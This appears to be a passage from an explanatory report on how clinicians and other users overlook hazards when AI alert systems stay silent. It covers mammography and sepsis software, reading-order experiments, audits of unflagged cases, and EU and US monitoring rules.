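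An amber signal must take less of people's attention than a full alert to be worth giving. With the figures used earlier, a full alert is worth giving only when the risk is above 1 in 696. Suppose an amber signal takes a tenth as much attention and reduces the miss rate by a fifth as much, or 13.9 points. It is then worth giving at any risk above 10/(10 + 0.139 × 100,000), or about 1 in 1,400, and the average risk in the amber cases is higher than that. But the remaining silent cases now look safer, so people may check them less. If the miss rate for the five hazards still among them rose by 14 points, the gain would disappear.

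In breast screening, AI software has missed cancers that it scored just below the alert threshold. Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, followed 15,356 women at six sites in Germany. The software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10, and the researchers treated a 10 as an alert. The software missed 13 of the 115 cancers found, and eight of those 13 had a score of 9.

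The researchers then calculated the effect of a different rule, which added score-9 cases in which the software detected a possible mass and dropped score-10 cases with only weakly suspicious calcium deposits. With this rule, the software would have found at least 107 cancers instead of 102, but flagged 1,759 women instead of 1,223, or about 107 more women flagged for each additional cancer found. They devised the rule after seeing which cancers the software had missed, so it would probably do less well on new patients. A hospital might still give the score-9 cases an amber signal and a quick second look, without sending them all to a conference.

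A designer can also split the existing alerts into two levels. In the 90% system, a red level with a 1% false-alarm rate would contain 73 hazards and be right 6.8% of the time. The other alerts would contain 17 hazards and be right 0.4% of the time. People could then respond faster to the red alerts, but the same cases would stay silent, so this would not help with misses.

### Whether people understand the grades

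Cunningham, Drew and Wolfe (2017) compared graded marks, which showed the strength of the evidence, with marks that were either present or absent. Untrained people searching artificial images generally did better with the graded marks.

People have more trouble when they must work out the risk themselves. In *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?* (2022), 28 radiologists estimated the probability of cancer in mammograms they never saw. For each one, they read the share of women with cancer, the software's sensitivity and false-alarm rate, and whether its result was positive or negative. Their estimates were too high by an average of 30 percentage points. They overestimated the risk after both positive and negative results, even when a stated sensitivity of 100% meant that a negative result ruled out cancer.

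This seems to contradict the experiments in which silence reassured people too much. Part of the overestimate may come from the scale, because the correct answer after a negative result was never above 5%, so almost any careless answer would be too high. The radiologists also had no image to search. A person might overestimate a probability when asked for one and still end a real search too early.

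In a second experiment in the same paper, 25 people without medical training said whether they would recall each patient for more tests. They often said yes even when the probability of cancer was at or near zero. However, a recall had no consequences for them, while a clinic has to find staff for every extra examination.

The radiologists gave little weight to how common cancer was. A designer should therefore calculate and display the remaining risk instead of listing the rates and leaving users to combine them. The experiment did not test such a display, so it is unclear whether "1 in 9,500" would lead people to search more or less carefully than a blank screen would.

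### Telling people that the system can miss

The easiest remedy is to warn people about the system's mistakes. Kunar and Watson (2023) tested two versions of such a warning in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*. In each of three experiments, 40 people without medical training looked for masses that the researchers had copied into healthy mammograms. A red box correctly marked 60% of the masses, was in the wrong place for 20%, and was absent for the other 20%. A quarter of the healthy images also had a box.

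Half of the participants read a statement about the benefits of the marks, and the other half read a warning. The table compares the two groups.

| Images with a mass | Warning | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Marks can cause you to miss a cancer if you use them wrongly | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| 50% | Marks are often wrong, so ignore them | Fewer when the mark was in the wrong place | Fewer on marked healthy images |
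| 10% | Marks are often wrong, so ignore them | No clear difference | Fewer on marked healthy images |

Neither warning measurably reduced misses of unmarked cancers. The strong warning mentioned that people sometimes fail to search properly, but its instruction was about how to treat the marks. It mainly reduced compliance, whereas the problem with a silent system is reliance. A general instruction to check was also not enough in the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues.

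Even the one reduction in misses is uncertain. It was only just statistically significant, and no group read a neutral statement. The comparison group had read that the marks were accurate and should be used. This advice may have made that group miss more, in which case the warning itself did little.

The strong warning did not increase misses among correctly marked cancers, so people evidently kept using the marks. Kunar and Watson think the red boxes attracted attention too strongly for people to ignore. A hospital can hardly buy software and then tell its radiologists to disregard it, so a more practical statement would be about the silence itself, such as "this system leaves one cancer in five unmarked". In the third experiment, an image without a mark had a 2.9% chance of containing cancer, compared with 10% for all images. Nobody told participants the 2.9% figure, but they could have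 learned that the absence of a mark made cancer less likely but was far from ruling it out.

The first experiment also included harmless masses, and people had to say whether a mass they found was cancer or harmless. They more often called a cancer harmless when the mark was somewhere else on the image. The marks therefore seem to have affected how people judged a mass they had already noticed, as Alberdi and colleagues suspected with real mammogram readers. Kunar and Watson caution that their laboratory's other experiments did not always show this effect.

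### Searching before seeing the marks

If marks influence both searching and judgment, one remedy is to hide them until the reader has decided. US rules for this type of mammogram software require readers to view the image without the marks first. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, tested that order with 20 people who had no medical training. Each person judged 1,000 mammograms with the marks visible from the start, and 1,000 first without the marks and then again with them. One image in ten contained a cancer, and the marks were right and wrong in the same proportions as in the later experiments on warnings.

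People who searched first missed 21% of cancers, compared with 29% when the marks were visible from the start, and gave no more false alarms. The improvement came from cancers with a mark in the wrong place. Among correctly marked cancers, misses rose from 6% to 11%, perhaps because people who had already judged an image healthy were reluctant to change their minds. Kunar suggests sending cases to a third person when the software marks something after the first reading.

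Searching first therefore adds misses among correctly marked cancers, and their number grows as the system improves. In this experiment, 60 of every 100 cancers had a correct mark. If the overall figures count each cancer equally, searching first added 3 misses among those 60 and prevented 11 among the other 40. At the same rates, the added and prevented misses would be equal if the system's sensitivity were about 85%. If the figures instead give equal weight to the three kinds of image, as Kunar's statistical test does, the break-even sensitivity is about 74%. Both estimates are rough, but they suggest that an order that works well with mediocre software could do harm with excellent software unless readers take late marks more seriously.

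Some of the improvement may also be an artifact of the scoring. Participants reported only whether a cancer was present, not where it was. Someone who saw a misplaced mark and changed her answer to "present" would get credit for a cancer she had never noticed. Kunar thinks participants sometimes assumed the software had spotted something they had missed. If this were common, false alarms on marked healthy images should have risen too, but they did not rise measurably.

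### Does judging first help when there is no mark?

Kunar's experiment can test Karraz and Shahin's claim that judging first cannot help when a system is silent, because it required people to judge every image first, including those that never received a mark.

But the experiment did not show that the rule helps with cancers that have no mark, since misses of these cancers did not differ significantly between the two orders (p = 0.14). With only 20 participants and 20 such cancers in each condition, it could not rule out either a useful benefit or none. Karraz and Shahin may therefore be right that this intervention does little, although they are wrong that nothing can intervene.

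A likely obstacle is that people know the marks are coming. Kunar cites an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues (2019), in which people looked at less of the image during their first search when marks would follow than when they had no software. Such a first judgment is not really independent, because the reader is already relying on the software. Kunar's experiments had no condition without software, so they cannot show whether her participants also searched less. The participants spent only about 1.3 seconds on the first judgment and half a second on the second, far less than a radiologist would.

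A hospital could record readers' first judgments and tell them how many hazards they had found before the marks appeared, which would give them a reason to search properly the first time. This would take more time and record-keeping, and these experiments did not test it.

Letting people choose when to see the marks was less successful. In Kunar's other experiment, participants asked for them on only 34% of images, and were not significantly more likely to ask when a cancer was present. They missed 32% of cancers, compared with 26% when the marks always appeared. False alarms fell from 30% to 17%, mostly because participants didn't see many of the wrong marks. Many participants answered implausibly fast, and Kunar had to discard 14% of the data. Optional marks may suit tasks where false alarms are the main problem, but people who don't know they have missed something have no reason to ask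 for help.

### Second reader or concurrent reader

Radiologists call software a "second reader" if its marks appear after the radiologist's own search, and a "concurrent reader" if they appear with the scan. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance* (Singh, Gunda and colleagues, 2026) reviewed seven studies of software that marks lung nodules on CT scans.

| | Second reader | Concurrent reader |
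|---|---|---|
| Studies reporting sensitivity | 5 | 3 |
| Sensitivity without software | 21% to about 73% | 64% to 72% |
| Sensitivity with software | 38% to 86% | 80% to 84% |
| Average change in reading time | 78 seconds longer | 11 seconds shorter |
| 95% confidence interval for the change | 58 shorter to 213 longer | 499 shorter to 476 longer |

Both arrangements helped radiologists find more nodules, but the review cannot show which is better. Only one study reported sensitivity for both, and the others used different scans, software and readers. The estimates of reading time are too imprecise to favor either one. In the three studies that the researchers could combine, software raised sensitivity by about 14 percentage points. Four of the five studies that counted false alarms found between 0.05 and 1.86 more per scan with software.

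Singh and colleagues call their findings exploratory and warn that their confidence intervals understate the true uncertainty. The averages also include both the nodules the software marked and those it missed, so they could hide a loss among the missed ones.

In principle, a second reader has the advantage that it can only add findings, provided the rules forbid radiologists from withdrawing a finding because the software did not mark it. This protects everything they found on the first look, but not what they would have found if they had searched more carefully.

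### Adding a reader or replacing one

In their German study, Lehnen and colleagues hid the software's results until both radiologists had finished reading, so the results could not influence either reading. Every case that a radiologist or the software had flagged then went to a conference for discussion. The researchers also calculated what would have happened if the software had replaced one of the two radiologists.

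| | Two radiologists | Two radiologists and AI | One radiologist and AI (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 105 | 115 | 110 or 111 |
| Cases for the conference | 1,403 | 2,264 | 1,848 |
| Women recalled | 689 | 838 | 704 |
| Individual readings by radiologists | 30,712 | 30,712 | 15,356 |

As a third reader, the software found ten more cancers, but it also led to 149 more recalls and 861 more cases for the conference, or about 15 recalls and 86 discussions for each additional cancer. In another study, Ng and colleagues reduced this burden by having a single radiologist review the cases that only the software had flagged, and reported a 7% increase in cancers found.

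Replacing a radiologist would have halved the number of readings and found about as many cancers as two radiologists, or slightly more. Compared with the three-reader arrangement, it would have found four or five fewer cancers but recalled 134 fewer women. A program with too few radiologists could reasonably prefer it.

However, the calculation assumes that the remaining radiologist reads as well as before. The radiologists in the study knew that a colleague would read the same mammogram, and they could not see the software's results. A radiologist paired only with an AI might become more careful, or might start to rely on it. If she also saw its results before reading the mammogram herself, all the problems of reading order would apply again.

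The types of cancer found also differed. All nine invasive cancers that only the software found were of a comparatively slow-growing type. Four of the 13 it missed were triple-negative cancers, which tend to be aggressive. The software found eight of the 12 triple-negative cancers, and the average radiologist found ten. With so few cases, this gap could easily be chance, but it gives a screening program reason to compare the types of cancer found as well as the totals.

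The 115 cancers in the study include only those that at least one reader found, so the three-reader arrangement has an apparent sensitivity of 100% by definition. Cancers that all three readers missed would appear only later.

### Reading low-risk cases once

These arrangements all try to keep people checking when the system is silent, but a screening program can use the silence to decide where fewer checks are needed. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested this approach with more than 100,000 women in Sweden. Software scored each mammogram, then one radiologist read the low- and intermediate-risk ones and two read the high-risk ones. The radiologists could see the software's marks. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

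According to Lehnen and colleagues, the MASAI arrangement found more cancers and reduced radiologists' workload while recalls and false alarms stayed stable. Readings fell by about 44%. But finding more cancers at screening would not by itself show that the reduced checking was safe, because some low-risk women might have had cancers that a second radiologist would have caught.

Interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds, are a better test. The trial's final results, published in *The Lancet* in 2026, showed 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. Chance could explain the difference, but the results met the trial's aim of showing that the AI arrangement was not appreciably worse. This is the best evidence for acting on a system's silence, because it comes from a large randomized trial and counts cancers that screening had missed.

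The German data help explain why the arrangement can work, since the software's manufacturer says its algorithm is the same one used in MASAI. A score below 10 multiplied the odds of a known cancer by about 0.12. The true factor is somewhat higher, because the data leave out cancers that everyone missed. The software gave such scores to about 14,100 women and missed 13 known cancers among them. One radiologist would have found eight or nine of these, and a second would have found the other four or five, or roughly one cancer per 3,000 second readings. A screening program could well find more cancers by using those hours to read high-risk mammograms.

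MASAI's interval-cancer rate shows only the net effect of harms and benefits, so it does not rule out harm from reduced checking. Some women's cancers may have been missed because only one radiologist read their mammograms, while others were found because of the software's marks or the extra attention to high-risk cases.

The trial also does not support leaving low-risk mammograms unread, because a radiologist still examined every one. In the German study, the software alone found 102 cancers, nearly as many as the 105 found by two radiologists. But if only the women it flagged had gone on to further assessment, the screening program would have missed the 13 cancers the software did not flag, including the four triple-negative ones. The first human reading finds roughly one of these cancers per 1,700 mammograms, nearly twice as many as the second, so it is harder to give up.

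### Practice with misses

People can also learn how a system fails before they depend on it. Kunar and Watson recommend training that shows health workers when the software is wrong, but did not test it. Some direct evidence comes from a small experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in which people used a computer aid to diagnose faults in a simulated plant. Those who had experienced its failures during training checked its advice more thoroughly afterward, though not completely. The failures in that experiment were wrong diagnoses, which are easier to notice than a missing alert.

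Practice on ordinary cases would teach people little about misses, because the 90% system misses only about one hazard per 10,000 cases. Training therefore has to include far more misses than people will meet at work, and it should state the true rate so that they don't conclude the system is useless.

Teaching people which hazards the system misses is probably more helpful than making them generally suspicious. Radiologists could practice on the hazy ground-glass opacities that the two lung-CT systems often missed, and doctors on prescriptions in which the dangerous drug is missing from the patient's record. They would then know what to look for when no alert appears, and could spend less time on hazards that the system detects reliably.

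The benefit of the exercise may fade, just as people's monitoring of a steady system declined in the flight simulation by Parasuraman and colleagues. Users who go a year without encountering another miss may return to their old habits, so trainers should repeat the exercise, especially after an update changes what the system misses.

### Precautions that silence cannot cancel

Some checks are cheap enough, and some hazards serious enough, that people should always carry out the check. If r is the residual risk, q the share of the remaining hazards that the precaution would catch, and L the loss from an overlooked hazard, the precaution is worth its cost K in a silent case when:

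K < r × q × L

In the earlier example, L was 100,000 and a false alarm cost 100. A check that finds half of the remaining hazards is then worth up to about 5 when the 90% system is silent, and up to about 21 when the 60% system is silent. On the ward where the hazard is ten times as common, the same check is worth up to about 53 even with the 90% system. Staff there should keep checks that would be wasteful elsewhere, even though the same software shows them the same blank screen.

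This calculation should include the chance that the system is not working. Suppose a hidden fault stops all alerts 1% of the time. For the 90% system, this raises the average residual risk only from 1 in 9,500 to about 1 in 8,800. For a system with 99% sensitivity, the risk roughly doubles, from 1 in 95,000 to about 1 in 49,000. As detection improves, the case for a fixed precaution depends more on system faults and less on ordinary misses.

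Such a precaution works best as a fixed step, because people then don't have to decide whether to take it or estimate how much to trust the absence of a warning. A radiologist reads every mammogram, and a pilot sets and checks the flaps whether or not a warning sounds. Someone on a low-lying coast leaves after strong shaking without waiting to hear how high the tsunami will be.

Fixed steps can also fail, as the Spanair crew's checks did after an interruption. People may perform a check so routinely that they no longer notice what is in front of them. An organization should protect the steps from interruption and keep the list short, because every unnecessary item makes people more likely to rush through the necessary ones.

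### Matching the choice to the conditions

| Choice | Conditions that favor it | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Amber level | Many missed hazards score just below the threshold, and people can check amber cases quickly | The remaining silent cases look safer |
| Displaying the calculated risk | The system's probabilities are accurate for low-risk cases | Its effect on searching is unknown |
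| Warning that the system can miss | The warning names hazards that users can look for | General warnings did not reduce misses in silent cases |
| Searching before seeing marks | People examine every case anyway, and marks are often misplaced | People may dismiss correct marks |
| Marks only on request | False alarms do more harm than misses | People seldom ask, and overlook more |
| AI as an additional reader | A missed hazard is serious, and staff can handle more recalls | More false alarms and more discussion |
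| AI in place of one of two readers | Readers are scarce, and the remaining one works independently | The remaining reader may start to rely on the AI |
| One reader for low-risk cases | A trial has counted later diagnoses, and a person still reads every case | Some patients may lose a diagnosis even if the total improves |
| Training with misses | The system's blind spots are known | The effect may fade or become outdated |
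| Fixed precautions | The check is cheap, and the hazard is grave or faults are hard to see | People may rush or skip routine steps |

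## Measuring missed hazards after the system is in use

An organization has to choose among these arrangements using miss rates from tests. To learn whether those rates hold in daily work, someone must look for hazards in cases where the system gave no alert, and nothing in the ordinary routine prompts anyone to do so.

### Why misses go uncounted

Suppose staff investigate every alert from the 90% system and confirm the 90 real hazards. The other 10 will be found only if somebody notices them without an alert. If the silent miss rate is 77.8%, as in the prescribing experiment, staff would notice about 2 of them. The hospital would then know of 92 hazards, 90 of them with alerts, and would calculate a sensitivity of 98%.

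The error is larger for a weaker system. The system with 60% sensitivity misses 40 of 100 hazards, of which staff would notice about 9, so its apparent sensitivity would be 60 out of 69, or 87%. If staff checked as carefully as the students who had no software, they would notice about 20, and apparent sensitivity would fall to 75%. Apparent sensitivity therefore rises as staff rely more on the system, and it would reach 100% if they stopped checking.

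Incident reports do little to correct this because, as Karraz and Shahin argue, they may record only the clinician's oversight. The legal scholar Nicholson Price argues in *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI* that errors by medical AI often go unnoticed. Even injuries clearly linked to the software are not always reported to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and a hospital that notices a problem has no obvious way to tell others.

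Reports are also hard to interpret without knowing how many cases the system examined. Ten reported misses could be nearly all the misses that occurred or one in a hundred. *Methodologies for generating and evaluating clinical and performance evidence*, a review of research on medical devices, lists underreporting and missing denominators among the weaknesses of surveillance data, which researchers therefore use mainly to spot trends.

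### Auditing silent cases

A direct way to estimate missed hazards is to thoroughly examine a random sample of silent cases, those in which the system gave no alert. In the running example, the 90% system gives 5,085 alerts, which contain 90 real hazards, and gives no alert in 94,915 cases. Suppose an auditor examines 5,000 of these silent cases and finds one hazard. Each audited case represents about 19 silent ones, so the estimate is 19 missed hazards. The estimated total is then 109 hazards, and the estimated sensitivity is 90/109, or 83%.

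One hazard is very little evidence, though. The 95% interval runs from about 0.5 to 106 misses among all the silent cases, which corresponds to a sensitivity of anywhere from about 46% to over 99%. The system in the example misses 10 hazards. An audit of this size would find none of them 58% of the time, and the hospital might then report a sensitivity of 100%.

An audit that finds no hazards sets an upper limit on the risk. If the true risk per case is r, the chance of finding no hazard in n random cases is (1 − r)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when r is about 3/n, so finding no hazards in n cases rules out a risk above about 3/n with 95% confidence. If 3,000 audited cases contain no hazards, the limit is 1 in 1,000. That is the base rate in the example, so the hospital could not tell the system from one that never gives an alert. Showing that the risk is below 1 in 9,500 would take about 28,500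 cases with no hazards, and if the risk were exactly 1 in 9,500, an audit of that size would find no hazards only one time in 20.

A hospital may not need such precision. To tell a system that catches 90% of hazards from one that catches 60%, it could audit 20,000 cases that raised no alert and count the misses, expecting about 2 from the better system and 8 from the worse. If it took five or more misses to indicate the worse system, it would misjudge either system about one time in 20. At one minute per case, the audit would take about 330 hours.

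These calculations assume that the auditor finds every hazard in the sample, but auditors look through long runs of harmless cases, and volunteers missed 30% of rare targets under those conditions. A supervisor can measure how many the auditor finds by mixing known hazards into the sample without identifying them. If the auditor finds 40 of 50, the estimated number of hazards the system missed should rise from 19 to about 24, which lowers its estimated sensitivity to 79%. The auditor should also not know which cases had alerts, since the absence of an alert could influence her judgment as it does everyone else's.

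### Choosing which silent cases to audit

Most cases in a random sample are almost certainly harmless. In the example with an amber level, the 5,000 cases just below the threshold contained 5 of the 10 misses. Auditing all 5,000 would find about ten times as many misses as a random audit of the same size, which is useful for learning what the system gets wrong.

It is much less useful for estimating sensitivity. Suppose the hospital audits 2,500 of the 5,000 cases just below the threshold and 2,500 of the other 89,915, and finds three hazards in the first group and none in the second. The auditor examined half of the first group, so the estimate there is 6 misses. But finding none in 2,500 is consistent with a risk of up to 3/2,500 in the second group, or 108 further misses. The sensitivity could still be as low as 44%, and nearly all the uncertainty comes from the second group, where the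 auditor examined less than 3% of cases.

Sampling near the threshold also overlooks blind spots. A drug pair missing from the database has no score, and an image of a type the system cannot recognize may score very low. Auditors should sample heavily from groups that the system covers poorly, such as unreadable images, patients without a blood test, and hazards of a kind it has missed before. When the hospital combines the results, it must weight each group by its true size, or misses will look more common than they are.

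A hospital can do far fewer reviews by checking only the small share of patients who come to harm. It can list patients who later suffered a bleed or a cardiac arrest and check whether the system gave an alert beforehand, as screening programs do with interval cancers. This method does not count misses that did no harm or that ended in a death nobody investigated.

### Planting known hazards

Audits find hazards the system missed, but too few to estimate how often people overlook them. Self-tests check only that a known hazard produces an alert. To measure the silent miss rate, a hospital can plant hazards in fictional cases, suppress the alerts, and record whether users find the problems. If users overlook 78 of 100 planted hazards, the 95% interval runs from about 69% to 86%, which is precise enough for most decisions.

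The planted cases must resemble those the system misses. If the software tends to miss faint nodules, planting obvious ones would give a falsely low miss rate. Users must also learn that a case was fictional before anyone acts on it, so planted hazards suit a reading list or a prescribing screen better than an emergency room.

Frequent tests make hazards more common than usual, and people who know about the tests may check more carefully, so the measured miss rate is probably lower than the rate in untested work. A hospital that wants people to keep looking for hazards may therefore have a reason to continue the tests after the measurement is finished.

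### When successful alerts distort the figures

A system that forecasts an event, such as a cardiac arrest, is harder to score than one that detects an existing condition, such as a lung nodule, because staff who act on the alert may prevent the event. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) show in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* that the more harm such a forecasting system prevents, the worse it appears to perform.

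Suppose the 90% system correctly forecasts 90 of 100 events, and staff prevent 60 of them. The records then contain 40 events, 30 with an alert and 10 without, so the apparent sensitivity is 75%. The positive predictive value appears to fall from 1.8% to 0.6%. A hospital relying on these figures might retrain or abandon a system that had helped prevent 60 events. In simulations by Ansari and colleagues, raising the share of patients treated by 16 percentage points distorted the observed sensitivity by about 40% of its value and the positive predictive value by about 65%.

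Their correction adds the prevented events back:

true sensitivity = 1 − misses / (observed events + prevented events)

In the example, this gives 1 − 10/(40 + 60), or 90%. Estimating the prevented events is hard because it requires knowing how much the treatment reduces risk and how many more patients received it because of the system. If the hospital's estimate were 30 instead of 60, the corrected sensitivity would be 86%, so even a poor estimate can be better than none. But the method assumes that researchers have measured everything that affects both treatment and outcome, which they can't test. It also covers only systems that make one prediction per patient.

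Ansari and colleagues find that the negative predictive value needs no correction, provided the system influences clinicians only through its alerts. That condition fails if clinicians treat the absence of an alert as a sign of safety. Suppose the system misses 10 events that will happen unless staff intervene. Staff working without the system would prevent 5 of them, but staff who are reassured by the lack of an alert prevent only 2. The number of events in cases without an alert then rises from 5 to 8, although the predictor has not changed. A hospital that saw this rise might blame the software's accuracy when the cause was a change in how staff behaved.

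Alerts can also make a system look better than it is. An alert for sepsis may lead a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and common definitions of sepsis count those orders as evidence of infection. If this turned 50 false alarms into recorded cases, a system that caught 90 of 100 real cases would appear to have caught 140 of 150, or 93%. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, by van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), examines a more dangerous problem, in which acting on a prediction helps make it come true. For example, if a high-risk score led staff to stop treating a patient who then died, the death would count as a correct prediction.

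Withholding alerts for a random group of patients avoids all these distortions, but those patients lose the protection. If a hospital withheld alerts in 10,000 of the 100,000 cases, about 9 real hazards would lose their alert. At the prescribing experiment's rates, staff would overlook about 6 more of those hazards than if they had seen the alerts. The estimate would still be imprecise, because a system that detects 9 of 10 hazards could have a sensitivity anywhere from 55% to over 99%.

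Even an accurate measure of sensitivity does not show how much harm a system can prevent. Schuler, Bhardwaj and Liu (2020), in *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction*, imagine two models that each catch 100 events and miss 100. The models have the same sensitivity, but only the first is useful, because it catches patients whom treatment can help while the second catches patients who are already beyond help.

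### The Epic sepsis model

The measured miss rate depends heavily on what evaluators count, as the sepsis software made by the health-records supplier Epic shows. Hundreds of US hospitals installed the first version before anyone had evaluated it independently, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion*. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers reported results from 38,455 hospitalizations. The software detected 33% of sepsis cases and had a false-alarm rate of 17%, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. Its users had not recognized how poorly it performed because, the review explains, clinicians see alerts one patient at a time and cannot judge accuracy across a population.

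Epic had reported better figures. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined the onset of sepsis differently. He considered Epic's definition, which was based on billing codes, too imprecise to be clinically meaningful.

The timing of the alerts mattered just as much. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) examined 77,582 hospitalizations at Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis. They used the hospital's alert threshold throughout and changed only which scores they counted.

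| Scores counted | Sensitivity | Alerts that were correct | Ability to separate cases (0.5 is chance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 79% | 16% | 0.87 |
| Scores before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 38% | 8% | 0.62 |
| Scores before that point and before any sign of treatment | 20% | 5% | 0.47 |

In 85% of the sepsis cases, doctors had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the formal criteria. The software used such orders as inputs, so many of its alerts came after staff already suspected sepsis. Scores calculated earlier also draw on fewer test results, which would lower any model's sensitivity. The software alerted staff before they suspected sepsis in only 20% of cases, but most of the other patients were still treated because their doctors acted without an alert.

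Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own patients. It outperformed the first version at all four health systems studied by Wong and colleagues. With both versions set to catch 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of the new version's alerts were correct, compared with 7% to 14% of the old version's. The score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 on the 100-point scale, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could have a very different miss rate without knowing it. In August 2025, more than 100 organizations were still using the first version.

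The comparison may slightly favor the new version, because only its alerts were reaching staff and could prompt the cultures and antibiotics that define a case. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could inflate accuracy, but they found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the switch. Their definition also leaves out anyone who never received cultures and antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis both the software and the staff missed would not count as a miss, even though the lack of an alert harms such patients most.

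Two evaluations avoided the influence of alerts by running the second version without showing staff the scores. In the study by Tuttle and colleagues, the software caught 62% of cases, and the median warning time for those cases was two hours. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) covered 198,494 hospital visits in the Mass General Brigham system and compared three definitions of sepsis in official or research use.

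| Definition of sepsis | Cases | Ability to separate cases |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3, common in research | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| Adult Sepsis Event, for public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 |
| SEP-1, for hospital quality reporting | 2,366 | 0.94 |

A hospital using the last definition would count fewer than half as many hazards as one using the first, and would also see the highest performance score. When Dutta and colleagues counted only the system's scores from before the first order for a lactate test, an early sign that doctors suspect sepsis, performance under the first definition fell from 0.89 to 0.75. That is still far better than the original version's 0.47, so the improvement appears real, although the hospitals and definitions differed.

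None of these studies measured whether staff overlooked more sepsis because the software gave no alert. A hospital could measure this by first running the software in the background and recording how long patients with sepsis but low scores waited for antibiotics, then comparing this with the wait after the alerts went live. A longer wait would suggest that staff had begun to take the lack of an alert as a sign of safety, unless something else, such as staffing, had also changed.

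### Publishing both kinds of error

Weather services have an easier task because a tornado usually leaves damage whether or not anyone issued a warning. The US National Weather Service compares its warnings with storm reports and publishes two figures. The probability of detection, or sensitivity, is the share of tornadoes that had a warning. The false-alarm ratio, or 1 minus the positive predictive value, is the share of warnings without a tornado. Publishing both lets readers see when a service has improved one figure by making the other worse.

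The tornado record shares some of the hospital's problem. A tornado over empty fields may leave no trace, and forecasters have more reason to look for damage where they issued a warning, so unwarned tornadoes are probably the most likely to go unrecorded. Still, the service keeps a list of events separate from its list of warnings, and few hospitals keep a separate list of this kind for the hazards their software monitors.

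### What the rules require

US rules require manufacturers to tell the FDA, generally within 30 days, when they learn that a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. Hospitals have ten working days to report a death. A missed hazard can be reportable, but only if someone suspects that the device played a part. Some decision-support software falls outside the legal definition of a device. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* cites a finding by Dolin and colleagues that only about 9% of FDA-approved healthcare AI models had plans for surveillance after deployment.

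The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 26, 2021, goes further by requiring manufacturers to actively collect performance data throughout a device's life. They must report serious incidents within 15 days, or 10 if a patient has died. An incident can count even if the device caused harm only indirectly, so a late diagnosis after a missing alert could qualify. But a miss within the manufacturer's declared error rate may not count as a malfunction, in which case nobody would report it.

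The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on the systems' output. The Act leaves open whether the absence of an alert counts as an output. Providers must also state the system's accuracy in its instructions and monitor its performance in use, but they have some freedom to choose the measure and could report only the negative predictive value, which makes the system look good.

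These high-risk duties do not apply yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and emergency patient triage. For AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate, it postponed them to August 2, 2028. The Act as adopted in 2024 placed medical devices in this second group and left the reporting of most patient harm under the device rules. None of these laws requires anyone to measure the silent miss rate, so a buyer who wants it has to ask for it in the contract.

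### What to ask for, and when to act

| Figure | What a reviewer should check |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity, with its 95% interval | It comes from an audit of silent cases and counts hazards the system never examined |
| False alarms per shift | They come from the same period and threshold as the sensitivity |
| Sensitivity by site and type of case | No large group has a much higher miss rate than the average |
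| Share of hazards with an alert before staff acted | The count leaves out alerts that only confirmed what staff knew |
| Coverage and hours out of service | Someone tested for silent failures instead of waiting for complaints |
| Unaided, alerted and silent miss rates | People judged comparable hazards in all three conditions |
| Definition of the hazard | It has not changed since the last review, and it does not depend on staff having noticed |

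An organization should decide in advance which results will make it act. An example in *SMART*, a proposed format for documenting clinical AI, calls for quarterly reviews and a new validation if the base rate shifts by more than 10% or the separation score falls below 0.72. Fixed triggers are hard to explain away later, but neither of these would detect users who had stopped checking. The separation score could also fall below its threshold because the system prevented many events, so a reviewer should correct for prevented events before applying that test.

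Lowering the threshold makes sense if audits find many misses just below it and staff can handle the extra alerts. If the missed hazards have very low scores or none, a lower threshold would mostly add false alarms, and the system needs better data or wider coverage. If misses are concentrated in one group of patients, the hospital can stop using the system for that group and show "not assessed" instead. It might do this for patients under 34, among whom the sepsis software missed 35 of 54 cases.

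Withdrawing the system is justified when people overlook more hazards with it than without it and nobody can correct this soon. At the prescribing experiment's miss rates, people using a system with 83% sensitivity would overlook 20% of hazards. At 46% sensitivity, the bottom of the audit's wide interval, they would overlook 46%, which is still below the 49% overlooked without the system. The hospital could therefore keep the system without a larger audit.

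The same audit can't show whether the system helps experts who miss only 5% of hazards unaided and 1% with an alert. At 83% sensitivity, the system does net harm if these experts miss more than 24% of the hazards it doesn't flag. At 46% sensitivity, the limit is about 8%. Before deciding, the hospital would have to plant hazards to measure how often experts miss unflagged ones, and probably enlarge the audit.

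Staff who have relied on a system for years might overlook more hazards without it than they did before it arrived, at least for a while. A hospital can test this by openly switching the alerts off on a few wards, with extra checks in place, before it withdraws them everywhere.
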